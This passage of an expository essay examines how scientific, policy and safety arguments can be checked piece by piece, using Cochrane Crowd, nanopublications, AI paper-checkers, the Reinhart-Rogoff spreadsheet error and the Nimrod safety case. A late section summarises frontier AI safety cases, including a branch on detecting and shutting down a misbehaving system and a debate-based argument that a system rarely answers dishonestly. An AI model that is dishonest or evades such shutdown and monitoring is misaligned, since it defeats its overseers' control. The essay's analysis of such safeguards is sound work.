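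For the same reason, new evidence can force people to withdraw a conclusion that was reasonable when they drew it. Suppose a gambler learns that the roll is 1, 4 or 5, and bets on "4, 5 or 6", which then has a 2/3 chance of winning. If the gambler next learns that the roll is odd, it must be 1 or 5, and the chance falls to 1/2. If it is also less than 3, the chance is zero. The bet lost support even though each fact was true and each calculation was correct. A theorem can't lose support like this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more.

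The statement "given only that the roll is 1, 4 or 5, the chance of 4, 5 or 6 is 2/3" is a theorem, so Lean could check it and nobody would ever have to withdraw it. But a person has to decide whether "given only" describes the situation, which requires knowing whether anyone has left out relevant evidence.

### Volunteers who sort medical studies

Science uses untrusted contributors for some work. A systematic review combines the studies on a medical question, so someone has to find those studies among thousands of irrelevant papers. Cochrane, an organization that produces such reviews, asks volunteers to help through its website, Cochrane Crowd. In the site's oldest task, a volunteer reads a title and abstract and decides whether the paper reports a randomized trial, in which chance determines who gets which treatment.

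Under the agreement rule described in *Crowdsourcing in health evidence synthesis* (Noel-Storr, 2022), a record gets its final label when four volunteers in a row choose the same one without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, or if anyone answers "unsure", an experienced volunteer called a resolver decides. Volunteers become experts, whose votes count double, once they have classified 1,000 records and been right at least 90% of the time on both trials and other papers.

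In a test on 6,041 records that specialists had also labelled, the crowd found 457 of the 461 trials (99.1%) and correctly rejected 99.0% of the other records. Some of the studies it wrongly accepted had selected people at random but hadn't assigned them to treatments at random.

The rule relies on redundancy. If each volunteer wrongly rejected 5% of trials, independently of the others, four in a row would reject the same trial once in 160,000 times. Two experts with the same error rate would do so once in 400. The crowd unanimously rejected three of the 461, which is too few to measure how independent the errors were, but some of the missed records would have been hard for anyone. One abstract described its methods at the end, and in others it was unclear whether treatments had been assigned at random.

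A task using trial registry records shows a shared error more clearly. The crowd missed 24 of 1,036 trials, most of them apparently because a display fault hid the description of the study's design. Asking a hundred volunteers about each record wouldn't have helped, because they would all have seen the same incomplete page.

Cochrane also tests the crowd on records with known answers. Noel-Storr (2026), in *Cochrane Crowd*, reports that more than 39,000 people have joined and describes a new task on preventing dengue. Before the task went live, the crowd had to find more than 97% of the relevant studies in 2,000 records that the research team had already screened, and it found 99%. A test like this estimates how often the crowd will be wrong on similar records, but it doesn't identify which decisions are wrong, and it depends on the research team's own answers being right.

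Accuracy is lower on harder questions. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review of a psychological treatment, the crowd found 109 of 123 eligible studies, or 89%. The reviewers thought the crowd missed studies partly because its training included only five practice records. In an earlier review, a single resolver who didn't know the subject rejected eight relevant studies, reducing the share found to 84%.

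Cochrane can accept a small error rate because one missed trial often changes a review's result only slightly, whereas one false lemma invalidates a proof. The volunteers also judge only whether an abstract describes a randomized trial, so four careful volunteers would correctly label it as one even if a researcher had invented all the patients.

### Publishing claims separately

Some researchers want to divide the papers themselves. A nanopublication is a single small claim in a computer-readable format, with a record of who made it and where it came from. It might link a gene to a disease and cite the experiment that found the link. In *Nanopublications*, Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues (2018) counted more than 10 million of them, mostly in datasets about genes, proteins, drugs and other life science topics.

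Using nanopublications in place of ordinary papers is much rarer. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes a journal's special issue with 15 submissions, each a formal version of a scientific claim. Reviewers attached comments to individual claims and definitions, and each main claim received almost eight comments on average. Since a published nanopublication can't change, authors made corrections by publishing a new version, as agents do on Prove2Me.

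Many claims are hard to write formally. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) argues that requiring formal claims would often be unrealistic, and proposes letting authors use English sentences. This would make nanopublications easier to write, but readers could again interpret a word such as "significantly" differently.

Recording where a claim came from doesn't check it either. In 2011, someone could have published the false claim that neutrinos travel faster than light, with a link to OPERA's data and the right names and dates. A program could have confirmed that the format was correct and the link worked, but the link would have recorded only that somebody thought the data supported the claim.

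A newer project adds dependencies between claims. eLife's *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement* describes how Zachary Mainen, working with the journal, used AI to turn ten neuroscience papers into graphs containing 173 claims. He linked the claims to data and code, and recorded what happened when the analyses ran. An arrow in these graphs means one claim requires another. If a claim fails to reproduce, the claims that require it lose their support. Even if the first claim reproduces, the claims that require it may still be false, because their own evidence may be weak.

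### AI systems that check papers claim by claim

Since 2025, several AI systems have begun to do some of this checking. One of them, *FactReview* (2026), instructs a model to list a paper's important claims, split any claim whose parts need different evidence, and identify the evidence each one needs. When the model checks a claim against other research, it judges whether the evidence supports the claim, raises a concern or is insufficient.

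An AI system can assess more of a paper's claims than human reviewers do. *Science should be machine-readable*, a preprint by Sina Booeshaghi and colleagues, presents one called OpenEval. OpenEval extracted 1.96 million claims from 16,087 eLife papers, according to Good Science Project's *We can create the future of science right now*. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* reports that OpenEval assessed 93% of the claims in a paper, compared with 68% for human reviewers, and that the two agreed 81% of the time.

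The 81% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side approves a claim. If both approved 90% of claims at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Reviewers can also be wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a judgment is correct.

Planted errors are a better test, because the experimenters know what the system should find. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It found 60% of the 90 errors the team had inserted. It did best on mathematics, where it found 67%, and found 56% of the errors in ordinary text. The team also examined 316 mistakes that GPT-5 reported in published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%).

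Litvak (2026) ran a similar test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were justified.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful psychologist would ask whether the authors had measured many things and reported only the ones that worked. If someone deletes a necessary step from a Lean proof, the proof stops compiling, but a paper can lose an important sentence and still read smoothly.

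Even checking a claim against a single table can be difficult. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each claim came with two versions of a table or figure, one of which supported it. The best systems compared the versions and scored 98.1%. The best system that judged each version separately scored 24.3 points lower. Judging them separately is closer to checking a real paper, where the reader sees only one version.

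These systems are more useful for finding faults, which a person can often confirm, than for certifying papers. A report that finds no errors is only weak evidence that a paper is correct. If a checker finds each error with probability 60%, independently of the others, it will find all five errors in a paper only 8% of the time. The newest models may do better, but no published test shows that any of them catches every error.

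### Derivations, data processing and inference

A scientific paper can contain several kinds of reasoning, and some of them meet the five conditions for local checking much better than others.

Mathematical derivations can meet all five. For example, the OPERA team used the equations of relativity, the neutrinos' energy and an upper limit on their mass to calculate that this mass should slow them by less than one part in 10¹⁹. If a paper lists such assumptions, Lean can check the derivation, but not whether the assumptions are true. AI research has plenty of this work to do, since 54% of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported there were mathematical.

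Data processing, which turns raw recordings into a result, can be checked almost as a proof can. If a team publishes its data and code, anyone can rerun the analysis. Programmers can also verify parts of the code against a specification and test the code on data with a known answer. Adam and colleagues simulated 100 sets of neutrino data with an artificial time shift, and their analysis recovered the shift to within about 0.3 nanoseconds. But data processing doesn't meet the condition of agreed starting points. The same kind of analysis produced a false result in 2011 because one of its inputs, a fibre delay, was wrong.

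Inference from evidence fails more of the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggressive behaviour in children. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. A program can confirm the correlation but can't choose between these explanations. Like the arguments about film reviews, the step from correlation to explanation has no sealed interface, because an unseen fact could change the answer. As the die example shows, the support one step provides may also disappear when someone combines it with another step.

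Scientists can make part of an inference mechanical by agreeing on a rule beforehand. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than about once in 3.5 million tries. The original OPERA result met that standard. The rule protects against flukes, but it doesn't detect faulty equipment.

A project could therefore accept derivations and data analyses from strangers under rules much like those of a Lean project. Measurements are harder, because nobody can tell from a file of numbers whether a cable was properly connected. Someone has to inspect the equipment, or repeat the measurement with different equipment, as the ICARUS team did.

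## Policy analyses and safety cases

A government that wants to act on scientific evidence also has to forecast the effects of its actions and decide how much those effects are worth. Analysts combine the evidence, forecasts and value judgments into one recommendation. Untrusted contributors could supply and check some of these parts, but not always the ones people argue about.

### The parts of a recommendation

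Suppose a city is considering whether to install free smoke alarms in all the homes that lack them. The alarms last ten years and cost $200 each to install. An analyst estimates the benefit by multiplying five numbers:

- 50,000 homes have no alarm.
- One in 50 of them will have a fire within ten years, which makes 1,000 fires.
- One fire in 200 kills someone, which makes five deaths.
- Alarms would prevent 40% of these deaths, or two.
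- Preventing a death is worth $10 million, so the benefit is $20 million.

The cost is $10 million, so the analyst recommends the programme.

| Part | In the example | What a stranger could do | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Homes without alarms, deaths per fire | Collect the figures | Visit a random sample of homes and consult fire service records |
| Forecast | Fires in the next ten years | Make a forecast | Try the same method on past decades |
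| Causal estimate | Share of deaths that alarms prevent | Run or find a study | Ask experts whether something else could explain the result |
| Value weight | $10 million for each death prevented | Argue for a figure | No test exists, so someone with authority has to choose |
| Combining rule | Multiply, then compare with the cost | Write the calculation | Redo the arithmetic, and agree that the rule is suitable |

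The causal estimate is harder to check than the data. Households that buy alarms may also be more careful with candles, so a study comparing homes with and without alarms could exaggerate the alarms' effect. Redoing the study's arithmetic wouldn't reveal this.

### Five reasonable numbers

Now suppose a different specialist checks each of the five numbers and finds that the true value could be up to 30% lower or higher. If all five are 30% lower, the benefit is 0.7⁵, or 0.17, times the central estimate. If all five are 30% higher, it is 1.3⁵, or 3.7, times the estimate. The benefit could therefore be anywhere from $3.4 million to $74 million, about a 22-fold range, so the specialists' work doesn't settle whether the programme is worth $10 million.

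The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. If each true value is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the chance that the benefit is less than the cost is only about 6%. But if all five numbers are off by the same percentage, the chance is 28%. The errors could all be in the same direction if the analyst wanted the programme to go ahead and chose values towards the high end each time. A specialist who sees only one of the numbers has no reason to object to it being slightly high.

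The analysis can also leave out a better option. Suppose 80% of the deaths would occur in 10,000 older homes. Equipping only those homes would cost $2 million and bring $16 million in benefits, so the city's net gain would be $14 million instead of $10 million. All five numbers in the analysis could be correct and the recommendation still wrong, because nobody was assigned to look for missing options.

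### The error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

A famous dispute in economics shows how much checking the parts can achieve. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) grouped the records of 20 rich countries from 1946 to 2009 by government debt. Average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% in the groups with debt below 90% of GDP (a country's annual output), and −0.1% in the group above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending often cited the paper. It was the only evidence on how high debt affects growth cited in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013.

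Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce the averages and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff had published their country data, but not the exact years and methods they had used. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), the economist Robert Pollin at first assumed that Herndon had made a mistake, because Herndon was a student and Reinhart and Rogoff were eminent. Herndon needed about a month to convince him. Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet in April 2013.

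Anyone could confirm that a formula in the spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Someone had also copied New Zealand's growth as −7.9% instead of −7.6%. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) corrected these mistakes and changed two of the original paper's choices. The table uses their figures and applies the changes cumulatively, one at a time.

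| Change | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (the published figure) | −0.1% |
| Correct the copying mistake | 0.0% |
| Correct the formula | 0.3% |
| Restore the years that the paper left out | 1.9% |
| Count every year equally, not every country | 2.2% |

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the correction to the formula, and in *Errata* (2013) they recalculated the average and also got 0.3%. A student had found a mistake by two well-known professors, and nobody's reputation mattered once both sides could look at the same rows.

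But most of the difference between −0.1% and 2.2% comes from the choices about which years to include and how to average them. The paper left out several years of high debt just after the Second World War in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's economy grew by more than 7% in three of its four missing years. Its only remaining year of high debt was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because the paper averaged by country, this one year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

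Herndon and colleagues object that the paper kept US data for the same period, when the US economy was shrinking. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, replies that the data for the missing years had unresolved problems. He adds that economists often weight by country so that one country's peculiarities don't dominate the result. Herndon and colleagues acknowledge that 19 similar consecutive years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one. A program can't decide which side is right about these choices.

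Checking the choices separately would also have been misleading. The formula error, the omitted years and the weighting by country each lower the average from 2.2% to 1.9% on their own. Three reviewers who each examined one of these would have reported an effect of 0.3 points. Together, the three lower the average by 2.2 points, because the omissions leave New Zealand with a single terrible year and the weighting then magnifies that year's effect.

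The data were also uncertain. When Reinhart and Rogoff restored New Zealand's missing years but still weighted by country, they got 2.0% with one historical record of the country's output and 1.0% with another.

### Why the argument about debt continued

The corrected figures still showed slower growth at higher debt. Herndon and colleagues calculated average growth of 2.2% when debt was above 90% of GDP and 3.2% when it was between 60% and 90%. In their first response, Reinhart and Rogoff said the error didn't significantly affect their central message. They preferred medians to averages, and their original median for the highest group was 1.6%, compared with an average of −0.1%. The critique did undermine the idea that growth collapses suddenly at 90%, but Rogoff says he and Reinhart never claimed this.

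A correlation also doesn't show whether debt slows growth. Quartz's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* points out that slow growth increases debt, because governments collect less tax and spend more. Correcting the spreadsheet couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Heimberger (2023), in *Do higher public debt levels reduce economic growth?*, combined 816 estimates from 47 studies. On average, an extra 10 percentage points of debt went with growth that was 0.14 points lower. After correcting for journals' possible preference for studies that find an effect, Heimberger couldn't rule out an effect of zero. He also found no universal threshold above which debt slows growth. Salmon (2026), in *The Impact of Public Debt on Economic Growth*, surveyed the research and concluded that growth slows once debt passes roughly 75% to 80% of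 GDP. Thresholds may differ between countries. SUERF's *Explaining cross country heterogeneity in debt overhang thresholds* links higher thresholds to good institutions and a strong record of repayment.

Even a firm answer wouldn't have settled what governments should do. Spending cuts might raise unemployment now and growth in ten years, and people disagree about how to weigh the two. The public argument was mostly about whether to cut spending, but Rogoff says his research with Reinhart pointed to another option, writing off part of the debt in some of the worst-affected countries.

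### Safety cases and the Nimrod inquiry

Engineers have tried harder than policy analysts to write arguments that people can check in parts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries later adopted them.

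Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from the 1990s. A claim is a "goal", the reasoning that splits it up is a "strategy", and the evidence at the bottom is a "solution". For example, the top goal might be that a railway crossing is acceptably safe. The strategy could be to address each hazard separately, with one goal for barriers that close too late and another for barriers that drivers can't see at night. Test records would support each goal. Different teams can work on different branches, much as contributors to a Lean project work on different lemmas.

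A safety case can be neatly laid out as a tree and still contain a bad argument. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in an official inquiry and reported in 2009 that it had missed the main dangers. About 40% of the hazards had been left "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The company acting as independent adviser had endorsed the work without reading the reports.

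Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case had started from the conclusion they were supposed to test. Feakins and colleagues call this general problem "paper safety", in which people use a safety case merely to rubber-stamp a decision.

Other safety cases also contain mistakes in reasoning. In 2006, William Greenwell and three co-authors reported fallacies, such as leaving out important evidence, in real safety arguments about air traffic and nuclear waste. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that safety cases often rely on unstated assumptions. Reviewers may miss these assumptions if they mainly look for confirmation or lack the right expertise.

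### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that the sub-claims in a safety case should, wherever possible, guarantee the claim above them, not just support it. This usually requires a side-claim that justifies the step. At the railway crossing, the side-claim would be that the list of hazards is complete. Someone who later thinks of an unlisted hazard, such as ice on the rails, then knows which claim to challenge.

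Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a claim about a system's reliability rests on the fact that it passed 1,000 tests. An unreliable system would also pass 1,000 tests eventually, if nobody counted the failures. The evidence becomes much stronger if it says that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row with no other failures. One measure of the strength of evidence e for a claim c is

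(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

If the evidence is 90% likely whether or not the claim is true, the result is 0 and the evidence doesn't help determine whether the claim is true. If the evidence is 90% likely when the claim is true and 10% likely when the claim is false, the result is 0.8.

Authors also have to search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A separate team can also write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. Outsiders are well suited to looking for defeaters, because a single serious one is enough to show that the case needs more work. But somebody has to judge whether a defeater is serious. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that authors can include weak defeaters to make a case look well tested, and recommends that authors record their reasons for dismissing each one.

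### Safety cases for AI systems

AI developers have begun to use safety cases, and researchers have tried Assurance 2.0 on one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a hypothetical claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. One branch of the argument is the claim that staff could detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim is divided into three sub-claims, about monitoring, revising the safety case and an emergency shutdown.

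Even if the three times added up to seven days, the claim could still be false if staff waited between steps. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that there is no delay between steps. They support the sub-claim about the shutdown with a successful drill, and give a possible defeater, which is evidence that staff wouldn't follow the procedure under pressure.

This small branch has seven components that need support, counting the side-claims. Small doubts add up here as they do in a long proof. If the components are independent, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each one to be 95% sure of the branch. With ten such branches, confidence in all ten would fall to about 60%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for AI. The figures may also be unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in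 safety cases, which found that all of them could give implausible results.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, divide their argument into four claims about an AI system that does research inside a company:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate gives wrong or dishonest answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below some limit while the company uses the system.
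4. Errors below that limit can't cause unacceptable harm.

The limit acts like an interface between the last two claims. Once everyone agrees on a number, security engineers can work on the fourth claim without understanding the training. But the second claim requires a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find. Buhl and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

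Some safety engineers think AI researchers divide their safety cases too much. Feakins and colleagues criticize a proposal for a separate safety case about pretraining, the first stage of building a model, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They cite engineering experience but no example of an AI safety case that failed for this reason. Still, the most important hazards may be ones that no single branch of a safety case covers.

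Comparing each version of a system only with the one before it can hide a gradual increase in risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims that a new version is at least as safe as the last. Suppose the tests can't detect an increase in risk of 5% or less. Ten successive versions could each pass while the risk rose by a total of 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63.

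### Where the five conditions fail

Authors can state many sub-claims exactly, such as a shutdown within seven days, but "acceptably safe" depends on who has to accept the risk. Side-claims help reviewers check each step separately by listing what it assumes. However, the list may be incomplete, and a new hazard can undermine a step that looked sound.

In both policy analyses and safety cases, uncertainty grows as people combine parts. Only arithmetic and a few tests with clear results can be accepted on a mechanical check. Starting points can also be disputed or false. The two sides in the argument about debt couldn't agree which years to include, and the Nimrod's engineers had all agreed on a starting point that was false.

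### Disagreements over values

People can agree on every fact about the smoke alarms and still disagree about buying them, because better data wouldn't show how much preventing a death is worth. If it is worth $10 million, the programme brings $20 million in benefits. If it is worth $4 million, the benefits are $8 million, which is less than the cost.

Values also affect parts of an analysis that look technical. Counting deaths treats a child and a 90-year-old alike, while counting years of life doesn't. Comparing total costs with total benefits ignores who pays and who gains. A stranger could do any of these calculations correctly, but choosing which one to use requires a value judgment. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding questions that involve value judgments from their safety case, but a government can't exclude them when deciding on its budget.

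Voting on each part separately doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three council members agree that the city should buy the alarms only if they would prevent two deaths and if preventing two deaths is worth $10 million.

| Member | Would the alarms prevent two deaths? | Is that worth $10 million? | Should the city buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
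| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a council can accept each premise of an argument while a majority rejects the conclusion, even though each member is consistent. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The council's decision then depends on whether it votes on the premises or on the conclusion.

However, analysts can separate the value judgment from the rest by stating it as an assumption. In the example, the programme is worth its cost if the factual estimates are right and preventing a death is worth at least $5 million. Anyone can check that statement, whatever their values, and the council can then debate whether preventing a death is worth that much.
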